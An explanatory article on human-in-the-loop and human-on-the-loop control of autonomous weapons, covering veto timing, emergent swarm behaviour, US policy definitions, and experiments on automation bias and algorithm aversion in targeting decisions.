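# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control of autonomous weapons, and monitoring for emergent behaviour

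## What do in-the-loop and on-the-loop control mean, and what is emergent behaviour?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Air defences with this ability have guarded ships and military bases for decades. Armed forces keep people in control of such weapons in two main ways. With a human *in the loop*, a person approves each attack before it happens. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If nobody can step in after activation, the human is *out of the loop*.

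The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe how a person relates to a weapon. They don't cover how weapons relate to one another, which matters once several of them exchange information and adjust to one another's actions. Such a group can behave in ways that nobody programmed into any of the weapons, so a supervisor who understands each machine perfectly may still misjudge the group.

### One engagement, step by step

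An engagement is one attack on one target, from detection to the assessment of the result. Suppose something is flying low and fast towards a warship. The ship's radar picks up an echo (detect). A computer joins successive echoes into a path and works out speed and heading (track). It compares the path with stored profiles, checks whether the object answers a friend-or-foe radio query, and labels it an anti-ship missile (identify). Several objects may be in the air, so a person or a computer has to choose which to attack first (select). Permission is given to attack that object (authorise), the ship launches an interceptor (release), and the radar shows whether the object is still there (assess). If it is, the cycle starts again.

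| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Track | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Machine proposes a label; a person can check it | Machine, with a person watching | Machine |
| Select | Machine ranks the candidates; a person chooses | Machine; a person can overrule it | Machine |
| Authorise | A person must act, or no attack follows | Preset rules; a person can forbid the attack | Preset rules |
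| Release | Follows the person's approval | Goes ahead unless the person stops it | Goes ahead |
| Assess | A person, using the machine's data | Machine and person; the person can halt further attacks | Nobody during the attack; the launching unit may check later |

The main practical difference, shown in the authorise row, is what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is too distracted or overloaded to act, a weapon with a human in the loop holds fire, while one with a human on the loop shoots.

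Under all three arrangements, people also write the rules, pick the area and the hours, and switch the weapon on before the cycle begins, so even an out-of-the-loop weapon attacks within limits that a person set. A weapon with a human in the loop can still be highly automated. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, list the tasks that machines already perform in an attack, from cueing and prioritising targets to timing the shot and homing in. They conclude that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless unless one names the task. They also distinguish a machine's autonomy from its sophistication. A landmine, for example, is a very simple device that operates out of the loop.

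### Three weapons in service

The air-to-air missile is a good example of a human in the loop, partly because the human knows and controls less than the phrase suggests. In a fight beyond visual range, as Scharre and Horowitz describe it, the pilot cannot see the other aircraft or an image of it. A computer presents a contact, usually from radar, along with its altitude, speed and any friend-or-foe signal, and the pilot uses this information to decide whether to fire. Some missiles then fly to a point in space before switching on their seekers, and the pilot relies on tactics to make sure that only the intended aircraft will be in view when they do. Many missiles cannot be recalled. The pilot is in the loop only because he or she chose the target, and may have relied entirely on the computer's description of it and have no influence over the missile after launch.

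Phalanx, a radar-directed gun on many warships, is an example of on-the-loop control. In automatic mode it searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires, and the crew can order it to hold fire. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defensive weapons supervised in this way. Countries built them because the time between detection and impact is too short for a person to approve each shot. The lack of time also limits the supervisor. Scharre and Horowitz concede that a person may be unable to prevent the first wrong shot and can then only stop later ones. They found three things that made this tolerable in practice: the weapons fired at missiles, rockets and aircraft rather than at people, they defended crewed vehicles and bases, and the supervisors were close enough to physically disable them.

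The Israeli Harpy is an example of a weapon with the human out of the loop. It is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that its crew launches at an area, where it circles until it finds something to hit. According to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Harpy in its autonomous mode can wait up to nine hours for radio emissions that match its stored library of enemy radars, then dive into the source. It uses conventional software and no machine learning. Neither a Harpy nor a fire-and-forget missile can be recalled after launch, but the pilot who fires the missile has chosen a particular aircraft, while the Harpy's crew knows only the kind of target it will attack.

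The same weapon can switch between these arrangements. Patriot, the American ground-based air-defence missile that shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, has a semi-automatic mode in which an operator must approve each launch and an automatic mode in which it fires unless the operator intervenes. It is therefore safer to speak of a weapon's mode than of its type. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, notes that some weapons can now operate with full autonomy and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous.

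### Where the terms came from

The "loop" is the engineer's control loop, in which a controller measures something, acts on it, and measures again. A person who steers a remote vehicle by hand is part of that loop. Once the vehicle can do some of the work itself, the person can give it goals, watch, and intervene when something goes wrong. Engineers named this supervisory control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, treated it as a central problem in the remote operation of submersibles that search for and recover objects on the seabed. By 2009, US Air Force planners were using "man on the loop" as another name for supervisory control of drones.

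*Losing Humanity* (2012), a campaign document by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, brought the three-way division to a wide public. It sorted robotic weapons into those that need a human command to use force, those that a human can override, and those that act with no human input, and it called for a ban on the last group. Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, credited the publication with clarifying a debate that had until then failed to distinguish these weapons from ordinary drones, which a person flies remotely.

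The proposed ban also covered some on-the-loop weapons. Human Rights Watch counted a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision was so limited that it was effectively out of the loop. That worry is reasonable for a gun that fires within seconds, and it means that classifying a weapon depends on how long the supervisor has and what he or she can learn in that time, not just on whether the design includes a stop button. Human Rights Watch's more recent *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes autonomous weapons without mentioning loops, as those that select and engage targets based on sensor processing instead of human inputs.

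### The American classes

The Pentagon issued its own vocabulary in the same month as *Losing Humanity*, November 2012, and the two do not line up. The current version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* records. The 2023 text has three classes:

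- A *semi-autonomous* weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Fire-and-forget missiles belong here, provided the crew's tactics keep other objects out of the seeker's view.
- An *autonomous* weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators step in and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

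Semi-autonomous corresponds roughly to in the loop, and operator-supervised to on the loop, but the directive counts operator-supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous ones. By the department's definition, Phalanx in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon, even though a sailor can stop it from firing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, obscures this by equating the directive's autonomous weapons with "human out of the loop" and presenting supervised weapons as a contrasting category. A reader who relied on it would conclude that the United States has hardly any autonomous weapons in service, although by the directive's definition its navy has had them for decades.

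The phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in the directive. Plenty of people who should know believe otherwise. CSIS quotes an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who said in 2021 that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle", and a four-star general who said much the same two months later. Allen's verdict on the colonel is that he was "simply wrong". The department asks for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise judgment by deciding when and where to switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets. (Campaigners for *meaningful human control* want a stricter standard, under which people must understand, direct and answer for each use of force.)

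Two details of the wording matter for groups of weapons. First, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and the weapon remains semi-autonomous while it attacks the tanks in that formation. A model of tank does not qualify as a group, since the weapon could then attack any example it came across. A single human decision can therefore cover several engagements, and how many depends on how broadly someone defines the formation. Second, the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon *can* do, while the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its users *intend*. The weapons that Just Security describes, which can operate alone but are not permitted to, fit both definitions.

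The U.S. Department of Defense also defines what this control is meant to prevent. An *unintended engagement* is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If a pilot authorises a shot at a radar contact that turns out to be an airliner, the engagement would naturally count as unintended even though a person approved it. The directive asks for unintended engagements to be reduced to "acceptable levels", rather than to zero, while the weapon still does its job, on the reasoning that a weapon that never fires would meet any stricter target.

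### Swarms and emergent behaviour

A *swarm* is a group of machines that coordinate with one another. A hundred drones that take off together but fly separate routes are a salvo, not a swarm, because no drone changes course in response to another. Military writers sometimes use "swarm" more loosely, for any case of one pilot directing many aircraft.

*Emergent behaviour* is a pattern in a group that arises from interaction among its members and is not written into any single member's rules. Suppose twelve drones search a valley for rocket launchers, and each follows two rules. It steers away from its nearest neighbour while staying inside the valley, and if a neighbour reports a launcher, it flies over to check and reports what it finds. The first rule spreads the drones evenly across the valley, although neither rule mentions even spacing. If one crashes, the others drift into the gap. The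 designer wanted this emergent behaviour, because nobody has to draw up a search plan or revise it after a loss. Now suppose one drone reports a launcher in a farmyard. Its neighbours fly over and report the launcher too, which draws their own neighbours, and soon all twelve are circling the farmyard and the rest of the valley is unwatched. This pattern is also emergent, but the designer did not want it.

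Neither pattern is a malfunction. In a malfunction, some part stops working to its specification, as when a lens cracks and the drone reports launchers that aren't there. In the farmyard, every part worked and every drone followed its rules. Emergence also differs from a surprising output by one machine, as when a drone with a working camera labels an irrigation pipe as a launch tube. A rough test is to fly the drone alone. It will still mislabel the pipe, but it cannot converge on a farmyard with eleven others. The two can combine, since a mislabelled pipe can start the rush to the farmyard.

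The U.S. Department of Defense requires testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", but its glossary does not define the term. Scharre and Horowitz apply it to a single machine whose behaviour one could not predict directly from reading its code, and give the example of a robot that taught itself to walk. Under that meaning, a test team could meet the requirement by studying one drone thoroughly and never flying two together. The department defines *failure* broadly, as any inability of a system to perform as intended, whether the cause is a coding error, enemy jamming or a situation that nobody anticipated. That definition covers twelve drones with no faults over one farmyard, because nobody intended them to perform that way.

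## What changes when a person vetoes attacks instead of approving them?

When a person vetoes attacks instead of approving them, an attack goes ahead, rather than being withheld, if the person does not respond. Thomas Sheridan, who helped develop supervisory control, ranked automation on a ten-step scale, which Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) reproduce in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army report on air defence. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At step six, it allows the operator "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The operator can see the same screen, suggestion and evidence at both steps.

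People stay silent for many reasons other than agreement. The display may lag, another target may take the operator's attention, or jamming may cut the radio link. When attacks need approval, any of these can stop the force from firing at a missile heading for the ship, whereas under a veto they can let through an attack on an airliner that the machine has mistaken for a missile. After an approved attack, investigators know that someone pressed a button, though perhaps without much thought, but if nobody vetoed an attack, they can't tell whether the supervisor agreed with it or never saw the target.

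### The time budget

The *veto window* runs from the moment a supervisor can see a planned attack to the last moment anyone can stop it. The window closes when a gun fires, but it may stay open longer for a missile. Hawley (2017), who worked on the Patriot system for 35 years, notes in *Patriot Wars* that a crew can abort an interceptor in flight.

In an illustrative case, a supervisor has 10 seconds to veto an attack. The display takes 1 second to show the target's details, the supervisor takes 2 seconds to notice them and 6 to judge them, and the command takes 0.5 seconds to reach the weapon. The veto arrives after 9.5 seconds, just in time. If the system flags a second target at the same moment, the supervisor notices both together but has to judge them one after the other, and finishes 15 seconds after the alert. The second veto would arrive at 15.5 seconds, 5.5 seconds too late. An approval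 would take just as long, but a weapon that needed approval would have held fire in the meantime. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) study such queues in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, and warn that a faster tempo and more information could limit what networked forces achieve.

Some of the best measurements of how fast people intervene come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews this research. Response time is measured from the car's warning to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The review cites an analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing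 else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Within studies, the times typically have a long tail of slow responses, so a window based on the average would be too short for many people. Liang and colleagues recommend predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer. In the illustrative case the buffer is half a second, so a supervisor who takes 7 seconds to judge the target instead of 6 loses the veto. The figures for drivers are probably optimistic for weapons, because deciding whether a radar contact is an airliner is much harder than touching the brake.

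A proposal for a legal minimum rests on the same kind of evidence. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not cover defences that must respond without delay. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* bases the number on evidence that drivers need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of their surroundings, and that the picture keeps improving until about seven. As evidence that waiting can do harm, the article cites research in which position updates about ten seconds old made soldiers worse at identifying targets. This is weak support for an upper limit, because it concerns stale data and not time spent thinking.

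A five-second delay is shorter than the 9.5 seconds needed in the illustrative case, and ARI presents five seconds as the bare minimum for judgement to be possible. A delay also doesn't determine what the weapon does if nobody responds. A weapon that waits five seconds and then fires unless someone objects is still under human-on-the-loop control. ARI describes its rule as turning fully autonomous functions into semi-autonomous ones, but that would be true only if the weapon also had to wait for a person's approval.

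### An illustrative error count

An example with invented numbers illustrates how the default affects errors. Suppose a machine proposes 100 attacks, of which 95 are valid and 5 are wrong. A person reviews half of the attacks in time, catches 60% of the wrong ones in that half, and never rejects a valid one. Suppose also that the reviewed half contains half of the wrong attacks.

| Proposed attacks | Number | Go ahead under supervision | Go ahead under approval |
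|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, reviewed in time | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, not reviewed | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Valid, reviewed in time | 47.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Valid, not reviewed | 47.5 | 47.5 | 0 |
| **All wrongful attacks** | **5** | **3.5** | **1** |
| **All valid attacks** | **95** | **95** | **47.5** |

Supervision produces 3.5 wrongful attacks and 95 valid ones, while approval still produces 1 wrongful attack and only 47.5 valid ones. Approval therefore gives up half of the valid attacks to avoid 2.5 wrongful ones.

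Supervision and approval differ only in how they treat attacks that nobody reviews in time, which go ahead under supervision but not under approval. Let N be the number of proposed attacks, *e* the share that are wrong, *r* the share reviewed in time and *c* the share of reviewed errors that the person catches. Supervision lets through N × e × (1 − r × c) wrongful attacks and approval lets through N × e × r × (1 − c), so the gap is N × e × (1 − r). If 5 proposed attacks are wrong and half of all proposals are reviewed in time, the gap is 2.5. Better training in spotting errors would raise *c*, which would cut wrongful attacks by the same number under both arrangements and leave the gap unchanged. More time or fewer targets would raise *r* and narrow the gap, which would vanish if the person reviewed everything in time. If the person reviewed nothing, supervision would allow all 5 wrongful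 attacks and approval would allow no attacks at all.

The model ignores that real reviewers also reject valid attacks. If they rejected a tenth of those they looked at, each arrangement would lose another 4.75 valid attacks. The reviewed half would also not be a random sample, because people run out of time in crowded and confusing moments, when the machine is probably also more likely to be wrong. Accounting for this would make supervision look worse. But the five errors may be one repeated mistake, in which case a supervisor who spots it once can switch the weapon off. The harm from missing a target also varies. A parked truck may still be there in an hour, but an incoming missile will hit something if nobody shoots at it.

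How often a person catches errors may also depend on whether they approve attacks or veto them. Cowen and Williams (2021), writing for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, call approval "management by consent" and veto "management by exception". They prefer consent because it keeps the operator engaged, except when there is almost no time to decide. But in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, 30 pilots who had to approve an automated flight system's proposed actions still often missed conflicts in them, especially under time pressure.

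### Why armed forces move to supervision

Speed is the oldest reason for having a person veto attacks instead of approving them, as with Phalanx. Hawley writes that Patriot crews first used automatic mode in combat against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Some defences have even less time. ARI gives the example of systems on armoured vehicles that stop incoming rocket-propelled grenades within milliseconds. A person could not approve or veto an individual shot in that time.

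After Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. According to Hawley, ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that procedure, so the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles arrived after the change. His account also limits the argument that speed justifies automatic fire. Patriot's automatic mode used logic from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded air, where it is much easier to misidentify an object, and Hawley's early studies found automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft.

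An attacker can leave the supervisor short of time by sending many missiles at once, as with the second target in the time budget. The Pentagon's directive exempts supervised weapons from senior review if they defend bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and select only objects as targets, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). But speed and saturation also weaken the veto and push the supervisor towards step seven of Sheridan's scale, where the computer acts and then informs the operator.

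According to Hawley and colleagues, supervisory control grew out of communication delays. Signals to a distant spacecraft take minutes or hours, so Sheridan proposed giving the craft some of the control. In Ukraine, the obstacle is radio jamming. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an essay from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, argues that approving each attack requires a communications link, time and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war has undermined all three. It describes a belt on each side of the front, about 25 kilometres deep by one commander's account, where jamming routinely cuts drones off from their pilots.

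But a veto also needs a communications link. If jamming cuts that link, an on-the-loop weapon either carries on with the human out of the loop or falls back on a fail-safe state such as holding fire. An enemy can therefore use jamming to remove human supervision or to stop the weapon from firing, depending on how it responds to a lost link. ARI treats lost communications as the strongest military case for autonomy and also as the situation in which unintended engagements are most dangerous, since nobody can recall the weapon.

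Jamming does not always force that choice. A pilot can pick the target while the link still works and leave the last stretch of flight to software, which keeps a human in the loop. Trench Art, a publication that covers the war, reports that such guidance spread widely on short-range drones in 2025 and on longer-range ones in 2026. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the success rate of strikes at about 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80% with it, and finds that people still made the engagement decisions. Most of that gain came from automating the flying, so it is not evidence for automating the choice of target. Pilots can also stay connected to drones through fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect.

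Finally, operators are scarce. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* describes developers automating reconnaissance, bombing and interception so that one person can run several drones. The more drones one person runs, the smaller the share of attacks they can review in time.

### Between approval and veto

A commander can also approve something broader than a single target. The Lieber Institute essay explains that the commander of a warship with the Aegis air-defence system chooses among stored doctrines that set how much the system does by itself against each kind of threat. Armies already use "kill boxes", areas in which forces may fire for a set time. The essay proposes combining the two methods for drones. Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells, rate the risk in each, and set a limit on autonomy that expires at a fixed hour.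 A drone approved for a given class of target could attack by itself in an empty cell, but would need a higher certification or direct human control in a cell with a hospital. When the time ran out or the drone crossed a boundary, it would switch to its most restrictive mode.

A drone can enforce such limits with an onboard clock and inertial navigation, which estimates position without outside signals, so jamming would not remove them. The weakness is that approvals can become outdated. A cell that was empty when the commander rated it may contain a bus full of civilians 40 minutes later, which the clock will not detect. The essay acknowledges that keeping the ratings correct as the battle moves is "the real work". Shorter approvals reduce this risk but take up more of the commander's time, which the scheme was meant to save.

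American policy contains a simpler version. The directive calls for weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, and otherwise to stop or seek further input from the operator. Scharre (2023) points out that the 2023 text added the limit on area, as the original mentioned only time. If the operator says nothing, such a weapon can attack within these limits but not beyond them.

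The default can also depend on the target, with approval for aircraft and a veto for missiles. This suits the difference in speed, but it makes the person's control depend on how the machine classifies the target. In 2003, after Patriot had shot down a British Tornado, commanders tried to add what Hawley calls a "second look". They left the system in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, and the system fired at once. The interceptor hit a US Navy F-18 that was flying where the missile should have been. The standby setting had made the order to ready the launchers an approval to fire, but the officer either did not know this or did not remember it.

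Another design lets a person re-enter the loop after activation. Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* recommends building command pathways into autonomous weapons so that people can override them when a situation falls outside the machine's data. Its example is a Soviet officer who declined to report an incoming missile strike after his computers gave a false warning that they rated as highly reliable. The essay predicts that people will hesitate to overrule a machine that is usually right, and recommends that armed forces encourage them to do so. It also recommends holding them responsible for unjustified overrides that make things worse, while excusing those that were reasonable at the time. These aims conflict. If a mistaken override can end a supervisor's career but staying silent cannot, a supervisor with doubts has a reason to stay silent, and with a human on the loop the weapon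 then fires.

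## How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

The illustrative error count assumed that a person catches 60% of the wrong attacks they review. In experiments, people have caught from about a third to nearly all of a machine's mistakes, depending mostly on whether they had other work to do and whether they could check the machine against their own evidence.

### Watching for rare failures

Supervising a weapon that usually works mostly means watching for rare failures, and people are bad at it. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer that jumped once a second around a blank clock face and report double jumps, which came 12 times in each half hour. They missed about one in six during the first half hour and more than one in four during the rest of the two-hour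 session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

People also look less often at a machine they trust. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Participants had to notice when the system occasionally failed to deal with a fault. They caught 82% of these failures when the system's reliability alternated between high and low, but only 33% when it stayed constant. People whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures, however reliable the system was.

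The researchers called this *complacency*. It seems to result more from how people divide their attention than from laziness. People with several tasks attend to whichever seems to need it, and give little attention to a system that has caused no trouble for an hour. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency affected experts as well as novices and that simple practice did not overcome it.

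Even a supervisor who notices a failure may be slow to deal with it. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions for car journeys with varying amounts of help from a computer, which then failed. After the failure, people who had left the decisions entirely to the computer took longer to make the next one than people who had worked by hand. They had taken in the same facts but understood less of what those facts meant. Researchers describe this as a loss of *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, raise the same worry about pilots who have to take back manual control. For a weapon's supervisor, the extra seconds use up part of the veto window, and the supervisor in the 10-second example had only half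 a second to spare.

### Accepting wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. The standard demonstration is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). In the experiment, 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions (Aviation Today, *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer*, 2000). The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the students' gauges were always right.

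When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it responded only 59% of the time, while students who had no aid and read the gauges themselves responded to the same events 97% of the time. Failing to act because the machine raised no alarm is an *error of omission*. Following a machine's recommendation when the gauges contradict it is an *error of commission*, and students did this about two-thirds of the time. The aid did modestly improve performance on the events it handled correctly, according to a related report, *Automation*.

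A human in the loop is exposed to automation bias too, since approving a bad target on a computer's recommendation is an error of commission. A supervisor who lets a bad attack go ahead because nothing on the display looked wrong is closer to making an error of omission. In a 2004 review of decision aids for aviation and military command, Mary Cummings warned that people tend to stop looking for contradictory information once a computer offers a solution, and that time pressure makes this worse. So people are least likely to check a machine's advice when time is short, which is when armed forces most want it.

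### Experiments with AI targeting advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries to see whether people treat AI as they treated the simple automation in the flight simulators of the 1990s. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The researchers then gave them advice that was correct or incorrect at random, said it came from either an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answer.

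People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as beginners' overconfidence: a little knowledge of AI makes people trust it, and more knowledge teaches them its limits. But a changed answer could be a correction or a mistake, so these figures measure reliance on AI, not error. The study also did not assign experience at random, and it included few experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The effect of competence is clearer. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every one wrong.

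In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to determine the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for skill at the task and other differences.

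Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. They conclude that *algorithm aversion*, undue distrust of a machine, was much more common than automation bias. Aversion can also be deadly, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner after acting against correct data from their own combat system. But the 45% figure is doubtful, because the researchers counted advice as rejected whenever people did not switch answers. They analysed 516 trials for the cadets, which is about the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. Many of the "rejections" were therefore probably cases where the AI confirmed a cadet's correct answer.

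Participants in another study were far easier to mislead. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated drone strikes with 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online. In each trial, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants it could make mistakes, and its answers were random.

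When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. Their accuracy in those trials fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online, which is worse than random guessing. The results differ from the cadets' partly because Holbrook and colleagues looked only at disagreements, but probably more because a cadet could compare the wings on the screen with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol that had vanished. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer had started out more confident, at 66 on a 100-point scale, than those who reversed it, at 49. A pilot who fires at a radar contact beyond visual range is closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets, because the pilot's only evidence is the computer's description.

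For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed officer cadets 20-second film clips in 2024 and asked them to shoot anyone who displayed hostile intent. Some clips carried a correct AI label, some a wrong one, and some none. The labels had no significant effect on 54 cadets who saw clear footage, or on another 27 who saw it dimmed and blurred. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

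The Australian cadets' own judgement was sometimes unsafe. In one set of clear clips, the researchers estimate that cadets made the right decision 94% of the time when a man in military clothing produced a rifle, but only 32% of the time when he produced an oddly shaped camera. They usually shot the man with the camera, and a correct label from the AI did not significantly improve their decisions. A warning is of little use to people who don't trust its source, and many of the cadets told the researchers that after seeing the AI make one mistake, they distrusted it for the rest of the session.

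The experiment closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. According to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the machine.

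That is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to AI more than to people. It is weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes, because someone can trust an AI less than an intelligence officer and still approve most of its wrong recommendations. Holbrook's experiment measured how often people gave way to bad advice but did not test whether they would also have given way to a human adviser, so the two results are compatible.

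### Why a more reliable machine is harder to check

A supervisor who defers to a reliable machine may be acting sensibly. Suppose a person and a machine each label 1,000 targets as military or civilian. The person is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the machine's.

| Machine's accuracy | Disagreements | Disagreements in which the machine is wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
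| 80% | 260 | 180 | 69% |
| 90% | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| 99% | 108 | 9 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 101 | 0.9 | 1% |

When the machine is 80% accurate, the person should usually trust their own judgement over the machine's. When it is 99% accurate, a person who overruled it at every disagreement would correct 9 errors and introduce 99 new ones. Always deferring to the machine gives the best overall score, but then the person never catches a mistake. The person improves the results only if they are more accurate than the machine in some recognisable kind of case, for instance because a second sensor shows them something the machine cannot detect.

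People also get less practice at catching errors when a machine is more reliable. Someone who reviews 50 targets a day will see five errors a day if the machine is 90% accurate, but only one every 20 days if it is 99.9% accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. By contrast, about half the labels the Australian cadets saw were wrong, so they soon learned to ignore the labels.

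For this reason, planners can't measure how well people catch one machine's errors and assume they will do as well with a better machine. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 targets and its supervisor catches 80%, so 20 get through. An improved machine makes only 10 errors, but the supervisor has relaxed and catches 30%, so 7 get through. The improvement cuts wrongful attacks from 20 to 7, but a planner who assumed the supervisor would still catch 80% would have expected only 2, less than a third of the actual number.

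### What the remedies achieve

In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This makes sense, since a warning can make people question the advice in front of them but can't tell them when to look for a problem that no alarm has announced. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The West Point results suggest that training can help, but Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove it explains the cadets' advantage. The cadets were already better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the civilians, although the adjusted estimates allow for this.

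In the same experiment by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews missed unannounced events and followed wrong advice as often as people working alone. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that holding professional pilots accountable for their decisions had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may only show that careful people feel responsible. Some pilots also remembered seeing instrument readings that would have justified their decision but had never appeared. Investigators should therefore check a weapon crew's account of what was on the screen against the recording.

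Telling people about the machine's weaknesses has had mixed results. Kahn and colleagues described some of their AI advisers as thoroughly tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, while the matched civilians made almost no distinction. Holbrook's participants deferred to a robot even though it had told them it could be wrong. A general warning doesn't help people decide which answers to doubt. A confidence score for each target might, if the score is low when the machine is wrong. The Australian researchers recommend testing such scores.

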